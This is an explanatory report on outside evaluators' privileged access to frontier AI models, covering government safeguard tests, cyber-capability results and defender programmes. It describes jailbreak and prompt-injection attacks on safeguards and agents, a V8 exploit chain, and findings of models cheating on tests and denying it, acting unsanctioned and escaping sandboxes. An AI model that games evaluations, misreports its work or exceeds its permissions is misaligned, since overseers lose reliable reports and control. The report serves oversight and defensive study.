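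This definition gives developers some control over the minimum. If they all stopped offering helpful-only versions, evaluators would find it harder to argue that best practice included them. Evaluators can still argue for more than AL1, because the Future of Life Institute lists activations and gradients among the Code's examples of adequate access, and Charnock and colleagues reserve full access to both for AL3. A developer could reply that the glossary covers only the access a given test needs. The Code is fairly clear on the kind of access that matters most here, since both readings include the versions with the fewest safeguards.

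Evaluators have written their own standard, AEF-1, through the AI Evaluator Forum. It sets minimum working conditions for outside evaluations, including "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". It also recommends that testers receive relevant information about training, internal results and known vulnerabilities, and be able to fine-tune any model that users can fine-tune. SecureBio, which helped write AEF-1 and has adopted it, says it meets the standard partly by requesting model versions without safeguards.

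The word "sufficient" is about as open to argument as "appropriate". An evaluator can use AEF-1 to justify a request or to explain why it turned down a job, but the standard does not require a developer to agree. Governments are also working on common methods. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), a group of nine countries and the EU, published best-practice guidance for outside evaluators.

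### Delivering the model safely

Most privileged testers use a programming interface. Their software sends queries to the developer's servers and receives the answers, so the model's weights stay on those servers. The developer can also let testers run some analyses of the model's internals through the interface, which returns only the results.

When material is too sensitive to send out, testers can work at the developer's offices, on monitored company computers or in supervised reading rooms. Brundage and colleagues compare this with company mergers, in which a separate "clean team" examines confidential records and stays out of decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. However, testers working on the developer's machines may reveal their own methods.

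Government testers' methods may be state secrets. AISI notes that working out in detail how an attack might unfold often requires highly sensitive information about the people who might attempt it. A test built on such information may have to run in a classified facility, where the government controls the machines and the developer's staff need clearance to see the questions. Even in its ordinary work, AISI gives each group of staff only the information it needs, and uses code names for the companies and each pre-release test.

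A secure enclave, which is a sealed part of a computer chip, could let a test run without the developer seeing the questions or the tester seeing the model's weights. Anthropic and UK AISI have tried this with software from the nonprofit OpenMined, but so far only on small systems that no customer uses.

Hurel and colleagues recommend established security measures whatever the access method. The developer checks the tester's security and screens its staff before granting access, and gives each person only the access the task requires. Staff log in with hardware keys, and their accounts expire automatically. Both sides also go through a checklist when the work ends, because a forgotten account may stay open for months. Hurel and colleagues make the developer responsible for all the technical measures and both sides for all the contractual terms.

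These measures address much of the developers' strongest objection, that deeper access could leak trade secrets or the model itself. The closest precedent among Hurel and colleagues' examples is Meta's LLaMA, whose complete weights appeared on a public file-sharing network soon after Meta shared the model with approved researchers in February 2023. That is a good reason not to share weights, but testers who use a model through an interface never receive them. Some risk remains, because researchers have stolen part of a commercial model using outputs from its interface, and log-probabilities can reveal a model's size and structure.

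Hurel and colleagues also rated the risks of each type of access, based on published research and expert opinion. They rated the ability to change a model's internals riskiest, with high ratings for tampering, bypassing safeguards, misuse and lingering access. Ordinary queries were among the safest, with a high rating only for jailbreaks and a medium one for misuse. The ratings don't cover helpful-only models separately, and a medium rating for misuse is probably too low for them. Someone who stole a tester's password to such a model would not need a jailbreak, and could use the model until the account expired or someone noticed.

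### How much time testers get

The EU Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no developer that had given outside testers more than the Code's 20 days. They report that Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, though elsewhere in the same paper they say the outside testers had one week. This example comes from one developer and predates the models of 2026, so it is a poor guide to current practice.

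On AISI's 2024 schedule, a tester with less than a week of access can run automated tests and do little else. These are AISI's lightest tests, and they take a few days to run, or one to two weeks including checks and a report. If they turn up something worrying, staff spend another week or two adapting their methods to the model and devising new attacks. The most thorough tests, with full teams of experts, take several weeks. Twenty business days, or four calendar weeks, allows time to follow up a surprising result.

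Developers object that waiting this long delays releases. Between December 2025 and July 2026, outside testers worked on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so a four-week wait before each release would have applied four times. The wait may also make the test less informative, because the developer may keep training the model and release a noticeably different version.

Testers can shorten the wait by preparing before the model arrives. AISI designs its tests, gets them reviewed and drafts the report in advance. It has also considered doing most of the work on an earlier, similar model, but it considers it an open question how similar the two must be. The Code's exception for models already proven comparably safe should exempt some minor updates. For a model that is much more capable than the last one, four weeks is a modest delay, and a developer can reduce it by bringing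 testers in earlier.

The demand on staff time is a more serious objection. Staff have to build the special version, set up accounts and answer questions, often in the busy weeks before a release. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to coordinate the work and using standard terms to reduce negotiation. Both would help, but engineers would still have to build the special version. The work may burden a small developer much more than a large one.

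### Running the test

Once testers have the model, their results depend on their computing budget and the software around the model. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that on UK AISI's simulated networks, raising the amount of text a model could process from 10 million to 100 million tokens (words or parts of words) improved performance by up to 59%, with gains continuing at the upper limit. A tester with a small computing budget may therefore underestimate a model's abilities even with every safeguard off.

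OpenAI advises evaluators on getting the best from its models, and asks those measuring ability to run at least one baseline test in Codex, its own coding tool. Testers are free to try other methods too. The request tends to make the model look more capable, which is the safer error when the aim is to rule out a danger. Critics could still fairly object that OpenAI is influencing how outsiders test its models, and the objection would be stronger if it asked them to use only Codex.

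Access to a model's reasoning can change how testers interpret a result. Since GPT-5, OpenAI has let METR and Apollo read its models' reasoning in some tests. In one of Apollo's tests, GPT-5.5 had a reason to underperform, because a high score might have led the developer to block its release or train the ability away. It answered correctly anyway, which looked reassuring, but its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected a test in 52% of the samples and in none of the comparison cases. Without seeing the reasoning, Apollo would have had less reason to doubt that the model would behave the same way outside a test.

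Testers also need time to read what the model did. METR estimates the longest tasks a model can complete at a given level of reliability, measured by how long they take a human. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had passed some tasks by exploiting flaws in the test, and leaving those out cut the estimate to about 6 hours. A team that had to report the first figure before a release would have overstated the task length by about a factor of two.

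### Reporting and publishing the results

The tester normally reports to the developer first, so that the developer can correct factual errors and fix any problems before attackers read about them. The report has to arrive while the developer can still change its plans, so AISI wants enough time to deliver its findings before release. In 2024 AISI was still working out how to tell a company about findings that might affect national security.

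The public often learns much less. Brundage and colleagues found that developers' system cards sometimes mention outside evaluators only in general terms, leave out their methods, or do not name them. Some secrecy is justified, since a full transcript might explain how to defeat a safeguard or handle a dangerous virus. But an outsider reading a redacted report cannot tell whether the missing passage was dangerous or merely embarrassing. Brundage and colleagues propose publishing a shorter version and giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators.

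SecureBio has published reports on its pre-release tests independently of the developers, including one on GPT-5.5, and plans to keep doing so when it thinks openness requires it. A contract that guaranteed every tester the right to publish independently would be stronger protection than one evaluator's policy.

OpenAI recommends that reports state what claim the test supports, which model version and safeguards the tester used, how much computing power the tester had, and how the tester checked for refusals, cheating and deliberate underperformance. These details would prevent many misreadings that come from comparing different versions of a model. To judge the tester's independence, readers also need to know who paid for the test, how long the tester had the model, and whether the developer could edit the report, but OpenAI's list omits these.

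### Can the tester be independent?

Critics object that developers can choose their testers, set the terms and influence what gets published. An evaluator that needs access to the next model has reason to avoid offending the company that grants it, even without any pressure. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard as warnings of what can happen when auditors earn most of their income from a few large clients. Evaluators will struggle to avoid similar dependence because only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models.

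The EU Code addresses part of the problem by requiring, in its glossary, that an "independent external" evaluator not depend on the developer financially, operationally or through its management, and be free to reach its own conclusions. The definition doesn't specify how much a developer can pay an evaluator before the evaluator counts as dependent. It also doesn't cover dependence on access, which affects even evaluators that take no money. Government institutes have their own budgets, but under voluntary arrangements they too rely on the developer's goodwill for access.

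Brundage and colleagues want evaluators to disclose their financial ties and the terms of their engagements. They also propose waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, an official body to supervise the auditors, and ways of paying them that bypass the company under review. If a company refuses access without a good reason, auditors should draw an unfavourable conclusion.

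Four proposed AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how much confidence an audit's final conclusion deserves, whereas Charnock and colleagues' levels describe what the tester receives. The AALs cover the whole company as well as its models.

| Level | Typical length | What auditors examine | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months | One system and its variants, some internal documents | Abilities that take skill to bring out, any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
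| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months | Parts of the model's internals, safety records, staff interviews | Undisclosed systems, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 (high) | Several years | All models and company activities, with continuous monitoring | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | Hardware checks and surprise inspections by several teams | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

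The cost figures are rough estimates. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they thought AAL-1 was achievable immediately and AAL-2 within months, but that the two highest levels still needed research. They count METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first AAL-1 audits.

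An AAL-1 audit can include switching off the classifiers, but auditors can remove and examine every safeguard only at AAL-2 and above. At AAL-2 they would also check that the model they tested is the one the company released. At AAL-1, auditors largely take the company's word for such things. That may be acceptable if the worst likely fault is carelessness, but it gives little protection against a company that deliberately gives them a weaker version.

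## What have government testers received, and what have they found?

CAISI in the United States and UK AISI have both received models without their usual safeguards, and both have published part of what they found. CAISI works under agreements with five developers. The agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI are the newest and date from May 2026. CAISI renegotiated the older two, with OpenAI and Anthropic, to fit the Commerce Secretary's directives and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. The agreements provide for joint research as well as tests.

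NIST reports that developers "frequently" supply models with reduced or removed safeguards when CAISI tests for national security risks. It does not say which developers do this or how many of the more than 40 evaluations CAISI had finished by then used such models. According to *US to evaluate upcoming models*, a news article on the agreements, the administration did not disclose their details or any controls that might follow from a bad result.

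CAISI also convenes the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a group of specialists from several agencies. Evaluators from across government may take part in the tests, and they regularly give CAISI feedback through the taskforce. The tests concentrate on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. A standards body probably has few experts on how a hostile group would build a weapon, so it needs other agencies to judge whether a model's answer would help such a group.

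The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* reported that the testing would take place there. NIST said only that the agreements support such testing, so some of the work may happen on unclassified systems.

### What UK AISI receives

Outsiders know more about UK AISI's access because OpenAI and Anthropic both described it in September 2025. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) covers tests of the company's protections against biological misuse. OpenAI gave the testers helpful-only models, non-public prototypes of safeguards, and its internal policy on what counts as misuse. It let them read the reasoning of its monitor models, which scan conversations for danger, so they could see why an attack had failed. It also switched off some protections so that the testers could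 examine others separately, and suspended the system that bans suspicious accounts.

According to *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), Anthropic gave both institutes a similar range of versions, from completely unprotected to fully safeguarded, along with the design of the safeguards, their known weaknesses and detailed lists of prohibited requests. The testers also saw live scores from the safety classifiers. An ordinary user learns only that a request was blocked, but the scores let a tester see whether the last change of wording brought it closer to getting through, and so improve an attack in small steps.

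With the unprotected versions, testers could develop an attack on a model with no defences and then adapt it to each added layer of protection. They could also score harmful answers more precisely by comparing them with the unprotected model's answers. A jailbreak that produces a vague, error-filled answer is less serious than one that produces everything the unprotected model can provide.

UK AISI confirmed the arrangement in general terms. Its *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* credits both companies with giving it the in-depth access it needed, including tools and safeguard details that are not public. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), which it published after models attacked real targets during a test that July, explains that as a trusted testing partner AISI can also switch off developers' cyber classifiers for hacking tests to measure what a model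 can do.

Much less is public about Google DeepMind. AISI announced a new research memorandum with the company in December 2025. In May 2026, it announced a partnership with Microsoft on dangerous capabilities and safeguards. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that the institute had found major safety gaps in models including Google's Gemini. None of this establishes whether Google supplied a helpful-only version, since testers can find such gaps in an ordinary product.

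The institute's researchers do not receive information about how developers train the leading models, according to The New York Times. Even the lowest access level that Charnock and colleagues propose includes basic facts about training data, so the institute, though well connected, has received less than their proposed minimum on this point.

The newspaper reported that the institute had roughly 100 staff and £360 million in government backing. CAISI was to receive about $10 million in 2026. The two sums may cover different periods, but the difference is large enough to help explain why so many of the detailed public results come from London.

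### The safeguard tests of 2025

CAISI's best-documented finding concerns ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses a computer and browses websites on a person's behalf. CAISI received the product early and used the time to learn how its parts fit together. After the release, it attacked the system and found two previously unreported security flaws. Under certain conditions, a skilled attacker could have used them to take control of the computer the agent was using in that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in.

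At first, the flaws looked useless to an attacker because of other protections. OpenAI attributes that early view to CAISI, while CyberScoop, a computer security news site, attributes it to OpenAI's engineers. CAISI then combined the flaws with a hijacking attack, in which an outsider plants instructions that the agent mistakes for legitimate ones. The combined attack worked about half the time. CAISI had used ChatGPT Agent itself to help find the flaws. OpenAI fixed them within one business day of the report.

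The two flaws mattered more chained together than either did alone. A conventional security team might have classed them as minor, and a team that studied only the model's behaviour might have missed them. CAISI had people who could do both kinds of work.

UK AISI worked with OpenAI from May 2025 through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. Its testers looked for universal jailbreaks, methods that defeat the safeguards across many different harmful requests. They attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and they attacked again, with meetings about once a week. The institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports.

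OpenAI responded by making engineering fixes, changing how it enforced its policies, and further training its classifiers. Some of the flaws were in the product's configuration, which let harmful material pass in or out without triggering the monitoring. Testing the model alone would have missed these flaws.

By the end, testers needed sophisticated techniques to develop a universal attack, and they set off many warnings while doing so. A real attacker would probably have lost the account before finishing. OpenAI reports that UK AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger than at the start, but OpenAI gives no success rates from before and after, so readers cannot check the size of the improvement.

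Both institutes worked with Anthropic to test several generations of its Constitutional Classifiers, a system for catching jailbreaks, on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before their release. Some attacks gave the classifiers false context, while others disguised harmful text or broke it into pieces that looked innocent. After the testers found one universal jailbreak, Anthropic restructured its safeguards, because a patch for that attack alone would not have stopped related ones. The testers also built software that refined a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one.

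Anthropic does not say how many flaws the institutes found, how often each attack worked or which institute found which flaw. Its account is still useful evidence about the access, because a company has little reason to publicise that government testers repeatedly got past its defences unless it believes the repairs were worth the embarrassment.

### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

UK AISI's most widely cited result is about a model's ability rather than its safeguards. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026 and withheld it from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit flaws in networks around the world. According to The New York Times, UK AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing. UK AISI published its findings six days after the announcement.

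AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports two kinds of test. The first was a set of capture-the-flag challenges at four levels, from tasks for people without security expertise to tasks for experts. On the two harder levels, the model had five attempts at each task, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. It succeeded in 73% of its attempts at the expert tasks. No model could complete any of these tasks before April 2025.

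Each of these challenges tests a single skill, but a real intrusion links dozens of steps. The institute therefore also used a cyber range called "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with four sections and about 20 machines. The attacker starts with a foothold inside the network and must complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control of it. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

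Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the whole range. It did so in three of its ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. With only ten attempts, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%, so the result is much better evidence that the model can do the task than of how reliably it does so.

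The model failed on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial control equipment. It got stuck in the office-computer part of the network, so AISI warned against concluding that it was bad at attacking industrial systems. On the first range, its performance was still rising at the 100-million-token limit.

The institute concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it access to the network. The test networks had no defenders, lacked many common security tools, and did not penalise the model for setting off alarms, so a well-defended company might have caught it early.

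UK AISI named the model and the computing budget but did not state which safeguards were on. This matters little for the successes, since the model completed the attack despite any safeguards. But readers can't tell whether a failure was a refusal unless the tester explains what happened, as the institute did for "Cooling Tower".

### Later results

In May 2026 the institute tested a newer checkpoint of the same model, which completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower" in three of ten, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026). The rise from three to six completions of "The Last Ones" is weak evidence of improvement, because two equally good checkpoints would show a gain at least that large nearly one time in five by chance. The completion of "Cooling Tower" is stronger evidence, because no earlier model had completed that range.

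A developer that based a May decision on the April result would have underestimated its own model. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* also distinguishes an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview from a stronger one from April, which Anthropic gave to Project Glasswing participants. That difference helps explain why published results for "Mythos Preview" disagree. UK AISI disclosed that it had changed checkpoints, but again did not state which safeguards were on.

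It is less clear which version of OpenAI's model the same report covers. UK AISI calls it GPT-5.5, but The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* (2026) labels it GPT-5.5-Cyber in the caption to the institute's chart. The model completed "The Last Ones" three times in ten, and which version it was affects whether refusals might explain the lower score.

Like METR, UK AISI estimates the longest tasks that a model can complete reliably. Given 2.5 million tokens per task, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% success rate on hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In November 2025 the institute estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend.

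The institute could no longer say by how much. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of the six every time, even with a deliberately low token limit. Such tasks take experts eight to twelve hours, though the institute had timed experts on only a few of them and estimated the rest.

In a joint assessment in July 2026, CAISI (2026) and UK AISI compared Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, with leading American models. In the clearest disclosure about safeguards, they stated that they had tested the American models with "system-level safeguards disabled" to reduce refusals. The public versions of those models have the safeguards on.

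The results on "The Last Ones" now span several models:

| Model | Reported | Average steps (of 32) | Full completions | What the testers disclosed about safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 | Nothing |
| Mythos Preview, earlier checkpoint | April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10 | Nothing |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | May 2026 | Not stated | 6 of 10 | Nothing |
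| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | Not stated | 3 of 10 | Nothing |
| GLM-5.2 (Chinese) | July 2026 | 11 | Not stated | Nothing |
| Kimi K3 (Chinese) | July 2026 | 17 | 1 of 10 | Its own safeguards did not stop it |
| Most capable US models, unnamed | July 2026 | 28.5 | 6 and 7 of 10 for the best | System-level safeguards off |

The second test in the assessment used 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model had to develop a working attack. The top result was being able to run any code the attacker chose on the target. Kimi K3 never achieved this, while the leading American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

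The testers had turned off the American models' safeguards, so the comparison is a fair measure of capability but misleading about what the public can do with the models. An ordinary customer of an American developer would face those safeguards. Kimi K3 attempted the attacks without refusing, and Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights. Kimi K3 may therefore have been more useful to an attacker without privileged access, though the two institutes did not check this by running the American models with their safeguards on.

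"System-level" probably refers to classifiers and other protections around the model. If so, the models' own refusal training stayed in place, and the American scores would still be minimums. The assessment also doesn't name the American models, so outsiders can't match the scores to a product or repeat the comparison.

Cheating complicates all these scores because it inflates them, as it did METR's first estimate for GPT-5.4, and switching off safeguards does not correct this. In July 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported that all five leading models in a UK AISI study had cheated on hacking tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked.

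By September, AISI was also studying what models do without permission. It found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on the software supply chain in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. This bears on how safely testers can run such a model.

### Which findings needed special access

CAISI attacked the released version of ChatGPT Agent, so a skilled outsider could in principle have found the same two flaws. Early access gave the team a head start in understanding the system. The team's mix of skills probably helped more, because the flaws were dangerous only when combined with an attack on the AI.

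CAISI needed even less from developers to test Chinese models. In September, CAISI (2025) found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. Anyone who knew the jailbreak could have run that test. CAISI later estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models, as Digital Watch reported in *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* (2026).

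DeepSeek's technical report had suggested a smaller gap between its model and competitors than CAISI found. CAISI committed to a set of tests before seeing the results, and the model did worse on some that DeepSeek had not reported, including a programming test that CAISI had kept private. Here the government contributed independent testing and unpublished questions. Access to a less-restricted version would have added little, because anyone with a model's weights can retrain it to remove its restrictions.

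UK AISI's safeguard work with OpenAI is the best case for deeper access. OpenAI says the testers used the monitor's reasoning, the design details and the suspended bans to find failures that would have been much harder for an attacker without that access to find. OpenAI also gave the testers prototypes of unreleased safeguards, which nobody outside the company could otherwise have attacked. Fixing a flaw at that stage keeps it from reaching the public. UK AISI's July 2026 study of the monitors that developers run inside their own companies also depended on the developers' cooperation.

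Tests under these conditions exaggerate the danger of attacks that set off many warnings, because the real system might have banned the attacker halfway through. OpenAI makes this point in its own defence. But an attacker may have many accounts, or may learn a finished method from someone else and never trigger the warnings that came with developing it. This point also does not apply to the configuration flaws, which let material through without any warning.

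Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published how many flaws the same team finds with and without the access, which would show how much the access helped. The institute can break safeguards with less access. The New York Times reported that the institute's testers got hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. The newspaper did not say whether they had special tools, so the case is only suggestive.

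UK AISI needed to be given access to Mythos Preview because the public could not use the model. Outsiders don't know whether it also needed a version with fewer safeguards. The scores for American models in the Kimi K3 assessment did require such versions. In Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1, classifiers cut the model's hacking performance to roughly that of an older model, which suggests how far such scores might fall with the safeguards on.

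AISI estimates that two leading open-weight models of 2026 matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. If the pattern holds, the unrestricted ability of today's closed models roughly predicts what anyone will be able to download within the year. A government that tested only the public versions would learn of that ability too late to prepare for its wider release.

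### What stays secret

In late 2024 the two institutes published joint pre-release tests of two American models, an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. CAISI's published assessments have since shifted to Chinese models. Those from 2026 on NIST's publication list cover DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, which CAISI compares with American models. CAISI (2026), for instance, judged GLM-5.2 similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released in December 2025.

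Outsiders can therefore check much of CAISI's work on models that anyone can download, but very little of its work on models that developers handed over in confidence. The count of more than 40 evaluations doesn't show how good the tests were, how many models failed them or what the developers did next.

The centre has also become less transparent. By October 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). That month Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials from the centre would move to the White House and answer to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, and that its staff were reporting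 to the White House.

NIST still publishes the centre's guidance, including a draft on how to measure how much AI helps people attempting a task. Other evaluators can use such guidance to copy the centre's methods, but not to check its results. Closer ties to the White House could give the testers more influence over what happens after a bad result. They also make it harder for outsiders to trust favourable results, because the White House has its own interest in how American models look compared with Chinese ones.

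UK AISI publishes far more, but it too shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies. Its survey of two years of testing pools the results and mostly leaves out the models' names. In one experiment, people without scientific training wrote laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. UK AISI found that those who used a leading AI model had 4.7 times the odds of producing feasible instructions, compared with those who had only the internet. This is among the most worrying results either institute has published, but readers cannot tell which model was used.

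Testers are justified in withholding some details, because publishing them could help attackers and developers might share less if every weakness became public at once. Neither concern is a reason to omit which safeguards were on. The Kimi K3 assessment gave that information in two sentences without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

OpenAI and Anthropic describe fixes prompted by the institutes' findings, but neither describes delaying or cancelling a release because of those findings. A classified test or a private conversation between a tester and a developer may have led to a delay or cancellation that was never made public.

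## Why do security defenders get less-restricted models, and on what terms?

Defenders and attackers both look for flaws in a program by reading the code, guessing where it might fail and trying to make it fail. Defenders then patch the flaws they find, while attackers use them to break in. A model that is good at finding flaws helps both, so developers want defenders to have it first. If defenders patch the flaws before similar models spread, attackers who get those models later will find less to exploit.

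In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic treats this head start as temporary. In June 2026, the company expected many other developers to have models as capable as its Claude Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and warned that they could release them without safeguards against misuse. OpenAI also describes a "narrowing window" for defenders. In *Fairwind Program*, Google DeepMind says its scheme aims to give defenders an early advantage.

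A head start would justify early access even with every safeguard on. Defenders also ask for looser safeguards because they often have to prove that a flaw is real, usually with a working attack. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber found that V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, sometimes skipped a safety check when converting values to integers, so an undefined value could become a very large number. If a program used that number as a position in a list, an attacker could read or overwrite memory outside the list. V8 has an inner barrier to contain such damage, but the model found a second flaw that let an attacker get past it. Without the second flaw, the first would have looked less urgent. OpenAI's researchers checked both flaws and reported them to Google, which issued a fix.

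Most defenders don't need the most permissive model. In OpenAI's August tests, the mainline GPT-5.6 Sol beat GPT-5.6-Cyber at finding flaws and writing them up. OpenAI attributes the difference to the Cyber model's shorter reports. It recommends that most teams start with the mainline model with its filters off, and apply for the Cyber model if their work includes staging attacks.

The head start is useful only if defenders can patch faster than rivals catch up, and if nobody leaks the model. The Chinese model Kimi K3 completed UK AISI's simulated company network in results published only three months after Mythos Preview's. Kimi K3 succeeded less often, so it had not fully caught up, but defenders would be unwise to count on much more than six months, the low end of Anthropic's range.

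### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on April 7, 2026, to give defenders access to Mythos Preview while withholding it from the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names 11 outside launch partners. They are Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, the hardware makers Apple, NVIDIA and Broadcom, the networking and security companies Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic monitored how participants used the model but did not block their requests.

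Partners paid $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. At those prices, a run of 100 million tokens, the budget UK AISI used on its practice networks, would cost between $2,500 and $12,500. Anthropic covered much of the early use with up to $100 million in credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

In June, after partners had reported more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Many work in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, which were thinly represented in the first group. Anthropic chose organisations where a successful attack could be catastrophic, and estimates that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting the model.

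Anthropic then began offering access through security tools, which teams can use without being Glasswing partners. In August, it announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* that the newer Mythos 5 was available in Claude Security, which scans code and suggests patches, and would soon be in partners' own security tools. The service came with safeguards and required human review, according to *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 for Security Audits* (Mboizi, 2026). Anthropic also planned to widen its Cyber Verification Program, which vets organisations for specific kinds of defensive work. The current version, Mythos 5.2, finds flaws better than its predecessor and broke out of its test environment less often in controlled tests, according to a November report, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026).

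### One model, two versions

The public had no version of Mythos Preview. Anthropic released its successor as a pair, Claude Fable 5 for everyone and Claude Mythos 5 for vetted users. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. The same is true of the later versions, 5.1 and 5.2.

The change made the defenders' head start more fragile. To misuse Mythos Preview, an outsider first had to get into an account with access to it. Anyone can open an account for Fable 5, so only the safeguards keep ordinary customers from the hacking ability that vetted defenders have. A jailbreak that reliably defeated those safeguards would end the defenders' advantage in a day, without any leak.

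On June 2, Anthropic wrote that releasing this level of ability to the public would need safeguards that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. It released Fable 5 before the end of that month. Either Anthropic made fast progress or it settled for safeguards that also block a lot of legitimate security work. The Fable 5.1 tests described earlier fit the second explanation, since the model's classifiers blocked so much that it performed like an older model at hacking. Blocking that much protects the public version fairly well, but it also gives more defenders a reason to apply for Mythos.

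### How many flaws have defenders fixed?

Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws its models have found, mostly in other people's software. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, has followed it since the spring. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) and Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, give the position on November 2:

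| Stage | Number | Share of all findings |
|---|---|---|
| Findings Anthropic reports | 37,966 | 100% |
| Listed in the public ledger | 7,349 | 19.4% |
| Left after removing duplicates and withdrawn entries | 5,276 | 13.9% |
| With maintainers, not marked as fixed | 4,866 | 12.8% |
| Marked as fixed | 217 | 0.6% |

The gap between findings and fixes is widening. Between September 8 and November 2, Anthropic's total grew by 11,813 findings, and the number of fixes in the ledger grew by 15.

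Much of the delay comes before a maintainer hears about a flaw. In October, six months after the launch, Anthropic had manually reviewed about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws. At that pace, reviewing the remaining 23,000 would take almost two more years, while Anthropic expected rivals to catch up within 6 to 12 months.

Anthropic responded by letting maintainers do more of the checking. It launched a scanner that they can run on their own projects, and sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to those who had asked for everything in bulk. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports. Of the 25 he had assessed by early November, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were of low severity. Anthropic claims that 94.2% of its findings are real. One project is a small sample, and unreviewed reports will contain more mistakes than reviewed ones,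 but a volunteer who discards three of every four reports loses time that could have gone into patches.

Garrity calls the result a "staggering failure", but the ledger is a poor measure of the whole programme because it appears to leave out what partners fix in their own code. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that Mozilla alone had used Mythos Preview to find and patch 271 flaws in its Firefox browser by late April, more than all the fixes in the ledger seven months into the project. Garrity traced 442 entries in the standard catalogue of vulnerabilities to Anthropic, twice the ledger's count of fixes but only about 0.5% of the year's entries.

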